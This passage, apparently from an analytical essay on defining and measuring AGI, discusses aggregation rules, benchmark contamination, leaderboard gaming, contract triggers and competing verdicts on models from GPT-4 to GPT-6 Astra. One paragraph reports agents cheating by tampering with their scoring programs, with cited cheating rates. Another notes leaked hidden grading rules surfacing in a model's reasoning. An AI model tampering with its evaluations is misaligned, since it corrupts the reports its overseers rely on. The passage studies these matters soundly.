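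The strictest schemes require a pass in every area, as Chojecki's does for its families of tasks. These schemes are very sensitive to measurement error. If a system is good enough in all ten areas but has a 10% chance of narrowly failing each test by bad luck, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. The designer has to allow for that by testing more or retesting near misses.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that whoever makes a claim about "most" tasks often also chooses the tasks, and can engineer the verdict that way. The same risk applies to the rule for combining scores and to the threshold. Fixing the tasks, rule and threshold before seeing any results removes much of this risk.

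### A profile in place of a level

One response is to publish the separate scores without an overall level. Burnell and colleagues do this with their ten faculties, and even *Levels of AGI* asks developers to document a model's mix of levels. The chatbots of 2023, for example, were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at mathematics.

Prunty and colleagues compare a profile to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which is more useful for predicting her future jumps than knowing that she cleared 85% of her past attempts at unknown heights. They argue that a weaker system whose failures are predictable can be more useful than a stronger one whose failures are not, because an employer can plan around predictable failures.

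*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. A driverless taxi needs little human direction but does only one job, whereas a chatbot may cover many subjects but take no action by itself. These systems need different kinds of oversight, which a single level wouldn't show.

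A profile still involves aggregation. Each entry combines many tasks, as GPT-5's 70% for reasoning does, and readers who want an overall impression will combine the entries themselves, using unstated weights. Converting scores to percentiles doesn't make the result neutral, because a system's average percentile is its mean win rate against the people in the sample, and a different sample can reverse the order of two systems.

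The best argument for a single level is that laws, contracts and forecasts often need a yes-or-no answer. But many of those decisions concern something narrower than generality. A regulator worried about systems that act without supervision can set a threshold for autonomy, and a hospital can set one for recognising emergencies, without deciding how much a high score in mathematics makes up for a low score in memory.

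## When developers train toward a known battery

Fixing the tasks, the rule and the threshold in advance stops anyone who claims a system is general from adjusting them afterward, but it also shows developers which tasks to train for. Once developers fit a system to those tasks, the battery no longer represents its task universe. Suppose a system can do 60% of the tasks in a universe and 60 of the 100 tasks in a battery. If its developer trains it to do 30 of the 40 battery tasks it fails, and the training helps with nothing else, its score rises to 90% while its success rate across the universe barely changes.

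### Four ways to raise a score

| What the developer does | Cheating or ordinary progress | Why ability elsewhere may not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the test items | cheating if deliberate, a mistake if accidental | the system can recall the answers |
| Trains on other tasks of the same kind | ordinary progress | the skill may not extend beyond that kind of task |
| Tests many versions and publishes the best score | ordinary testing, but misleading if the other scores stay hidden | part of the best score is luck |
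| Builds a harness for one test | ordinary engineering, unless the harness contains the answers | the designer's knowledge of the test does some of the work |

When a developer openly trains a system on tasks similar to those in the battery, the score may overstate how well the system handles unfamiliar work as badly as a leaked test would, even though the developer hasn't cheated.

Models sometimes cheat too, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's December 2026 rates included 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

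### Test items in the training data

*CoEval* (2026) trained a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then answered all of them correctly, while GPT-4o mini, a stronger OpenAI model, scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

The training improved more than the small model's memory. Its score rose 37.5 points from 62.5% on the public questions, and 21 points from 53% on the new ones. Its developer could truthfully say that it had got better at science questions, but the public score would exaggerate the improvement by about 16 points.

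Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found direct evidence of leaked tests in public base models, which have had their main training but no tuning as chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. Its HumanEval output even included a typo from the original. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero.

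Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models they tested. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions it didn't reproduce, close to its 98.6% on the whole test. It may have memorised those questions too, or it may be good at them, and once a test has leaked, nobody can tell which from the score.

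Grading rules can leak as well as questions. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying any vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When the model was working on tasks normally, an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's reasoning on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

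### Comparing public items with fresh ones

Outsiders usually can't look for test items in the training data because they have no access to it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, note that most models have no published figures on the overlap. The alternative is to compare scores:

inflation gap = score on the public items − score on a matched set of unpublished items

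This formula comes from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which also describes an earlier study of 20 models. Researchers built unpublished counterparts to a public question-answering test and checked statistically that the two sets were alike. Some models still scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version.

Results from 2026 vary widely. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because even a small change can make a programming task harder.

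*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well agents use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the private half. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. The paper treats these gaps as a reason for an audit, not as proof of contamination, which is sensible given the small number of models. If the public half is easier, every model will have a gap, so differences between developers are more informative than the overall average gap. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental abilities, found no sign of inflated public scores. Public and private results for 47 model configurations had a correlation of about 0.97.

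Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on questions from four benchmarks, then ranked them again on rephrased versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and none of these models moved more than three places. The method could detect deliberate contamination, since one model trained on the test items dropped 17 places on the rephrased questions. But the public models were from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result doesn't rule out a case like ERNIE's.

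A stable ranking is reassuring for a customer choosing between models, but it is weaker support for a claim of generality. If every model gains ten points from leaked test items, the order stays the same, but several models may cross a threshold that none would have reached otherwise.

### Practising the kind of task

Developers can prepare for a test without using any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation.

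The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on questions similar to the test items, but not on the items themselves. Both gaps shrank to about half a point as the older models caught up. The newer models had apparently already had more training on this kind of task.

Much of the newer models' original advantage came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions, and probably not from having memorised them. On two other tests, HellaSwag and the ARC science questions (unrelated to ARC-AGI), newer models did no better than older ones when the researchers checked which answer each model gave the highest probability. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, newer models scored 11–12 points higher.

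Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is "not a malpractice". They compare it to how runners prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, when the organisers allowed everyone to train at altitude. They propose giving all models the same preparation before testing. This makes comparisons fairer, but it requires suitable training data and permission to retrain each model, which a company may refuse.

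Equal preparation is also less suitable for judging generality, because a general system should cope with tasks for which nobody has prepared it. But people practise for exams and train for jobs, so preparation shouldn't disqualify a system. If a developer trains a system on so many kinds of task that it can do most of the work in the universe of tasks, it has become more general, at least on a scale that rates capabilities regardless of how the system acquired them. It is doubtful whether a system has become more general if it improves only on the announced kinds of task. Even the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect such narrow improvement, since hidden games rule out memorised solutions but not practice on similar games.

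### Picking the best version and the best harness

On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

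To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The margin of error on each copy's rating was about 20 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with that margin, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. Retesting the winner with new votes would remove this advantage. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting how many private versions each company can test at a time, for example to three.

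Access to the Arena's questions is another advantage. Users often ask the same things, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, though chat data would probably not be expected to improve factual knowledge much. The researchers disclose that some of them work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

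A harness can also change what a score measures. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, warns that agents with open internet access may find the published fix for an old bug instead of solving it themselves. Looking things up is a normal part of programming, so testers shouldn't always forbid it, but the score then partly measures search. A practical check is to freeze the harness before its designer sees the final tasks. If the score doesn't drop on those tasks, the harness is part of a more capable system and deserves credit.

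### Bribing a benchmark

How much training a model needs to rank first overall depends on how the test combines its scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues also treat datasets as voters, and training a model on a dataset as bribing that voter to rank the model first. They calculate the smallest number of bribes needed to put a given model at the top of the overall ranking.

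Under the arithmetic mean, the developer should choose the datasets with the most room for improvement. For a benchmark with m datasets, the answer is the smallest k for which

sum of the k largest possible gains ≥ m × (leader's average − model's average)

Suppose a model scores 50% on each of 24 tasks and the leader averages 77%. The model needs 24 × 27 = 648 more points to match the leader. If training on a task adds 50 points to its score, the developer has to train on 13 tasks.

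Under mean win rate, a perfect score on one task can't make up for ordinary results elsewhere. If the leader beats 95% of models on average and the developer's model beats half, training on k tasks brings its win rate to

(k + 0.5 × (24 − k)) / 24

This reaches 95% only when k is 22. These invented scores give the same answers as the medians Gordienko and colleagues found for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks.

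| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Majority vote between pairs | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100%, that the model's other scores don't change, and that competing models stay the same. Real training may produce a smaller gain, harm other abilities or help with related tasks. They acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer.

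The typical model also starts far behind the leader, so these medians are a poor guide to a serious contender. On MMLU, 14% of the 22 models could each reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on at most five subjects, compared with 5% under mean win rate. With so few models, that difference is uncertain. Finding the smallest set of tasks a model must train on to rank first under mean win rate is hard in general, but the researchers' software solved the problem for these benchmarks, so the difficulty offers little protection against such training.

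To earn a level, a system has to reach a threshold rather than overtake a leader. For the arithmetic mean, the same formula works with the pass mark in place of the leader's average. Under a rule that requires a pass on every task, the developer has to train on every task the system fails, which is a lot of work for a weak system but very little for one that fails only one task.

### Secret, renewed and rephrased tasks

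Held-out tasks are the most direct defence against memorised answers. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, has a public part, a secret part for the leaderboard and a reserve of 672 questions that will replace the secret part if it leaks. The public and secret parts rank 13 models almost identically, so if a new model does much better on the public part than on the secret part, the organisers have reason to suspect that it trained on the public questions.

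Keeping the questions secret means outsiders can't check whether they are fair or whether the answer key is right. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, publishes sample questions, which show the format but don't reveal mistakes in the secret ones. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so secrecy also depends on the company not keeping them.

Developers can tune a system to questions they never see. If they submit many versions to the same secret test and keep whichever scores highest, they learn about the test from the scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists this among the known routes of contamination. Limiting submissions and reporting rounded scores would reduce the problem. Keeping tests secret still seems worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because in a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), scores overstated ability most often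 when every test was public.

Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage from a leak, because old questions stop counting, and it would also keep a living benchmark up to date. But if one system scores 60% on this year's tasks and its successor scores 70% on next year's, the new tasks may just be easier. To check, testers can run the old system on the new tasks if it is still available. They can also repeat some tasks every year, but those may leak.

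Chatbot Arena shows how comparisons over time can become unreliable. Singh and colleagues found that the site had quietly stopped testing 205 of its 243 public models while the mix of questions kept changing. In their simulation, dropping one of four models halfway through changed the final ranking of the others.

Rephrasing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the subject matter the same, but it can change the difficulty. In the data that Xiao and Cheng used, rephrasing HellaSwag lowered the scores of uncontaminated models by about 21 points, so a tester has to correct for this before accusing anyone of memorising answers. Models trained on the rephrased versions escaped detection until the researchers compared those versions with newly written questions. Rephrasing can also help a developer hide contamination, because filters that search training data for exact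 copies of test questions miss reworded ones.

Independent testers can publish every result and use the same harness for all models, but they cost money, need access to the systems and may depend on the companies they test. Independence alone doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Chatbot Arena began as an academic project, but its organisers let some companies test far more private versions than others. The rules for access, repeated attempts and publication should therefore be public even if the tasks are secret.

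### A job that nobody announced

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng proposes a test with no fixed list of tasks. In his Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of work for a computer system or a skilled person. Each gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge might train them as call-centre operators, then have them take calls and receive feedback from the judge. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

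Ng argues that AI teams tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set of tasks covers only a narrow part of intelligence. His own test doesn't cover physical work, but it includes conversation and learning on the job, which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index mostly leave out.

Like any test built from long projects, this one would be slow and expensive. If each job needed one judge and one skilled person for all three of its eight-hour days, 100 jobs would take 4,800 hours of human work.

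Different judges might also choose different jobs, such as call-centre work or tax planning. Each would still be choosing a task distribution without writing it down. A better version would publish a list of occupations and their weights, draw jobs from it at random and keep their details secret until the test.

The organisers could publish recordings afterward so outsiders could check the judging, but the organisers would then need new jobs for the next test. Measuring systems against skilled people on every job would make results somewhat comparable across years, as long as the people's skills stayed roughly the same. Developers could still train for office work in general, but if their systems then did well on jobs drawn at random from a broad list, that would be real progress toward generality.

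### When AGI was a contract term

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how hard it is to tie money to a poorly defined threshold. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Huxiu reports that Microsoft would lose its rights to later OpenAI technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to keep AGI from becoming one company's private property, but the contract didn't clearly define the term. OpenAI had a financial reason to set a low bar, and Microsoft had a reason to insist on a high one.

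In 2023 the companies added a financial trigger, which Huxiu puts at around $100 billion in profit. Nobody can reach that by memorising test questions. But profit also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, so a narrow system could be very profitable, and a general one might earn little if rivals offered something similar for less.

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it could no longer decide by itself that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Without an agreed list of tasks, the experts would have had to decide what counts as AGI as well as whether a system met that standard.

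In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. In April they removed the AGI triggers. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and the revenue sharing until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. When reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about AGI that September, he said the term was no longer tied to the agreement and had become more of a concept related to the company's mission.

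Huxiu doesn't infer a motive from this sequence, and the change could have many commercial reasons. Fixed dates are much easier to enforce than a disputed claim about intelligence, but they don't depend on what the technology can do. To tie a contract to capability, both sides would have to agree on the range of tasks, a pass mark and a tester they trusted before either knew the result.

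## How the same models land at different levels, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of that year, three groups had published three different verdicts on it and its contemporaries, although they mostly agreed about what the models could do.

### Three verdicts on the GPT-4 generation

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, concluded that a pre-release version of GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Their tasks roughly covered the mental abilities in a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. They suspected that GPT-4 had seen the standard benchmarks in training, so they made up many tasks of their own, including drawing a unicorn in code. They didn't weight the tasks or set a pass mark,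 and they mostly judged the answers themselves. They also reported that the model planned badly and couldn't keep learning from experience.

In October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in an essay that AGI had already arrived. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they based this on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can do much more, because people can then ask it for almost anything.

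The tasks here are whatever someone can request in words, breadth is the only criterion, and the two essayists are the judges. With no minimum standard of performance, a system could qualify by attempting everything and doing most of it poorly. Musser also points out that language doesn't have this role in people, since some who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning in the same way.

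In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest AGI level on their scale. To reach that level, a system had to match or slightly beat an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks. The raters worked for the company that had built Bard.

These verdicts are closer than they sound. "Emerging AGI" is still a kind of AGI, so Morris and colleagues also regarded the chatbots as general to some extent, and Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 an early version of AGI. The two groups mainly disagreed about how well a broad system has to perform to be called AGI without a qualifier. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues set a much higher standard, requiring an AGI Score of 100%, and gave GPT-4 27%.

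### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale with five stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents, which can act on a user's behalf for several days.
4. Innovators, which help to invent new things.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

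OpenAI told staff that it was at the first stage and close to the second. That September it released o1, its first reasoning model, after which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had reached the second stage. OpenAI judged its own progress and published no set of tasks or pass mark for any stage.

The scale also assumes that systems acquire these abilities in order. That is unlikely when their abilities are so uneven, and the scale has no rule for placing a system that reaches a later stage while still weak at an earlier one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's 2026 model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. That looks like the fourth stage. But the same model completes only about one in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a poor result for the third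 stage.

### The claims made for o3

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. Using a very large amount of computation, it scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, far above any earlier model. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but didn't think o3 was AGI, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he considered it AGI. He suggested that readers ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He relied on the kind of question he likes to ask, judged the answers himself, and set no pass mark because he thought he would know AGI when he saw it.

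ARC Prize tested the released version that month. At its medium setting, the model scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, although untrained people had solved every puzzle in the second set. Neither result contradicts Cowen's experience, because a model can give excellent answers about economics or history and still be bad at working out an unfamiliar rule from three examples.

### GPT-5 and the case that AGI was already here

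At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman called it generally intelligent but said it still lacked something important for AGI as most people define it. His main example was that it doesn't keep learning after release. Hendrycks and colleagues found much the same weakness with the battery they published two months later, on which GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories and 57% overall.

The same model looked very different on other batteries. Professionals gave its office documents a 39.0% win rate on GDPval, while evaluators accepted only 1.7% of its Remote Labor Index projects. Its METR time horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, was 2 hours 17 minutes.

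In February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that machines had already reached human-level general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues reject perfection and universal skill as requirements, because the people we already call generally intelligent have neither. They also don't require superhuman ability or a mind that works like ours. We infer other people's intelligence from what they do, and they think the same evidence should count for machines. They cite a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people in the test as human.

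They mainly consider tasks that a system can do through language, and they compare the system with an ordinary individual. That standard sensibly corrects definitions that no person could meet. The argument is weaker on learning. Someone who can't speak Mandarin or write a legal brief could usually learn to, whereas GPT-5 couldn't retain what a user taught it from one session to the next without outside notes. A defender could answer that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, which is true, but an employer would have to arrange the work around the amnesia. The reply therefore supports a claim about intelligence better than a claim about the range of work a system can do.

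### Who called Astra AGI

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a closed press briefing with the phrase in the article's title. In an interview, Brockman said that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and that for him "we're there".

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days later. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, who had called the site "the birthplace of AGI". His post also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used in training (The Next Web, 2026). In March, before Astra existed, Huang had already said on a podcast that AGI had been achieved, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on Huxiu (吴, 2026). At the end of that month, Fortune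 (2026) still gave GPT-5's 57% as the best result on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery.

OpenAI's executives disagreed about progress toward AGI. Huxiu lists three answers from inside the company: a prediction that AGI would arrive by the end of the year, an estimate that the company was 80% of the way there, and Brockman's remark that AGI had become more of a concept. According to 吴, Altman had described AGI as an extremely vague term shortly before the launch.

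On September 10, the AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold. It then compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. These include the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, recent benchmarks, and the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and it says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

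Because results are missing, the public evidence covers far less than the claim. The gaps don't count against Astra, since some of these tests are decades old and have no standard version to run. The society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

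Under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which Franzen cites, Astra has to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The obvious test is OpenAI's own GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials.

### The same models on seven batteries

Most of the 2026 figures in the table come from OpenAI. Astra's result on the Remote Labor Index comes from Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The AGI Score is the total from Hendrycks and colleagues, and a dash means no data.

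| Model (year of release) | AGI Score | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 27% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 57% | 39.0% | 1.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | – | – | 15.8% | – | 87.8% | 17.4% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | – | – | – | 7.8% | 83.0% | 18.1% | 53.6% |
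| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | – | – | – | 30.2% | 73.2% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | – | – | about 21% | 62.7% | 97.6% | 41.4% | 59.3% |

The columns are imperfect records of progress. GPT-4's AGI Score dates from 2025, well after the model's release. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had more time and help than GPT-5 did in 2025. No model has a result in every column, so nobody can calculate any model's combined result on all seven batteries.

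The last three columns are easier to compare because OpenAI published them together. Even two models from one company in the same year rank differently depending on the benchmark. Fable 5 is almost 15 points ahead of Opus 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but almost 10 points behind it on AutomationBench, which is closer to everyday office processes.

Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 41.4% on AutomationBench and about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. The human baselines also differ. Astra is far above ordinary people on FrontierMath, where most would score close to zero, but well below the professionals whose freelance work sets the standard for the Remote Labor Index.

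Suppose a claim of generality covered only these two kinds of task and required a weighted success rate of 50%. Astra would pass only if mathematics had more than about 38% of the weight. Almost nobody's job is 38% research mathematics, but a company that wants to automate research might choose a weight like that.

Even broad indexes from outside testers, which combine many benchmarks, disagree about which model is the most capable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives results from Epoch AI's index, where Astra came first with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On the software engineering part of the index, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses an index built from a different set of tests, on which Astra and Sol both scored 61, five points behind Fable 5.1.

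### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, is one of the few people to have said in advance what would change his mind. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems manage eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they don't.

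They expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

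A panel chosen by both sides will judge the results. Developers may adapt a system to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and 10 person-weeks of work, but they can't use ten separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, including Marcus's test of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they didn't want advances in hardware to decide the bet.

The threshold of eight tasks out of ten is very high. A system that could do everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete only six. To pass, it would also need at least two of the four tasks at the limit of human ability, and hardly any person could do even one of those. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence instead of AGI. It also notes that Marcus helped to develop the definition behind the 57% score, which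 uses a well-educated adult as its standard. A machine could meet either standard without meeting the other. One that matched an educated adult in every way would not write prize-winning books, and one that completed eight of the ten tasks might still be unable to form lasting memories.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the model's launch, Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. Some of them now look within reach. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, although those games are tiny compared with commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of conversion the mathematics task requires. But that task requires a system to convert all 20 papers successfully, and one that converted 97% of such papers would have only a 54% chance of doing so. The judges have also not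 ruled on anything yet, so the lack of completed tasks is partly due to nobody having submitted a system for judgment.

### Sorting the disagreements

People who mean different things by AGI could keep disagreeing about a system even if they had identical information about it. Huxiu's conclusion that the amount of disagreement is evidence that Astra isn't AGI therefore doesn't follow. It assumes that the disagreement would stop if a machine had really reached AGI.

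Most of the dispute over o3 comes from testing it on different kinds of tasks, since Cowen asked it questions and ARC Prize gave it puzzles. Different choices of tasks also explain part of the dispute over Astra. For ARC Prize, an AGI has to be able to learn every skill that people can learn, and just as efficiently, while OpenAI's charter is about valuable work. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, says that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

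Astra scores 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam but 21% on the Remote Labor Index. The difference in scoring helps explain the gap, because the exam gives credit for parts of a project and the Remote Labor Index doesn't. The projects also differ, so scoring probably doesn't explain all of it. Whether Astra or Fable 5.1 comes first in a general index depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted.

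If all sides used one battery with fixed weights, these disagreements would no longer affect the scores. Cowen and ARC Prize would have the same results for o3, and the two indexes would merge into one. Anyone who thought the battery left out something essential could still reject it.

The choice of aggregation rule would still be unsettled. GPT-5's 57% and Fourati's 24% come from nearly the same ten ability scores, so rerunning the tests wouldn't bring them closer. The two sides would have to agree on how much a strength can make up for a weakness.

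Disputes over the threshold would also remain, and they account for most of the disagreement about the chatbots of 2023. Agüera y Arcas requires breadth but sets no minimum standard, Morris and colleagues say AGI in the ordinary sense means matching the median skilled adult, and Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on every ability. Forrester and Marcus differ over Astra in a similar way, since Forrester accepts a barely competent system as AGI and Marcus wants evidence of abilities that few people have.

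A shared battery wouldn't settle arguments about the harness either, unless it also fixed the test conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. However, the harness changed the score more than the verdict. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, knew about the 99.9% and still said that the evidence to call Astra AGI was lacking.
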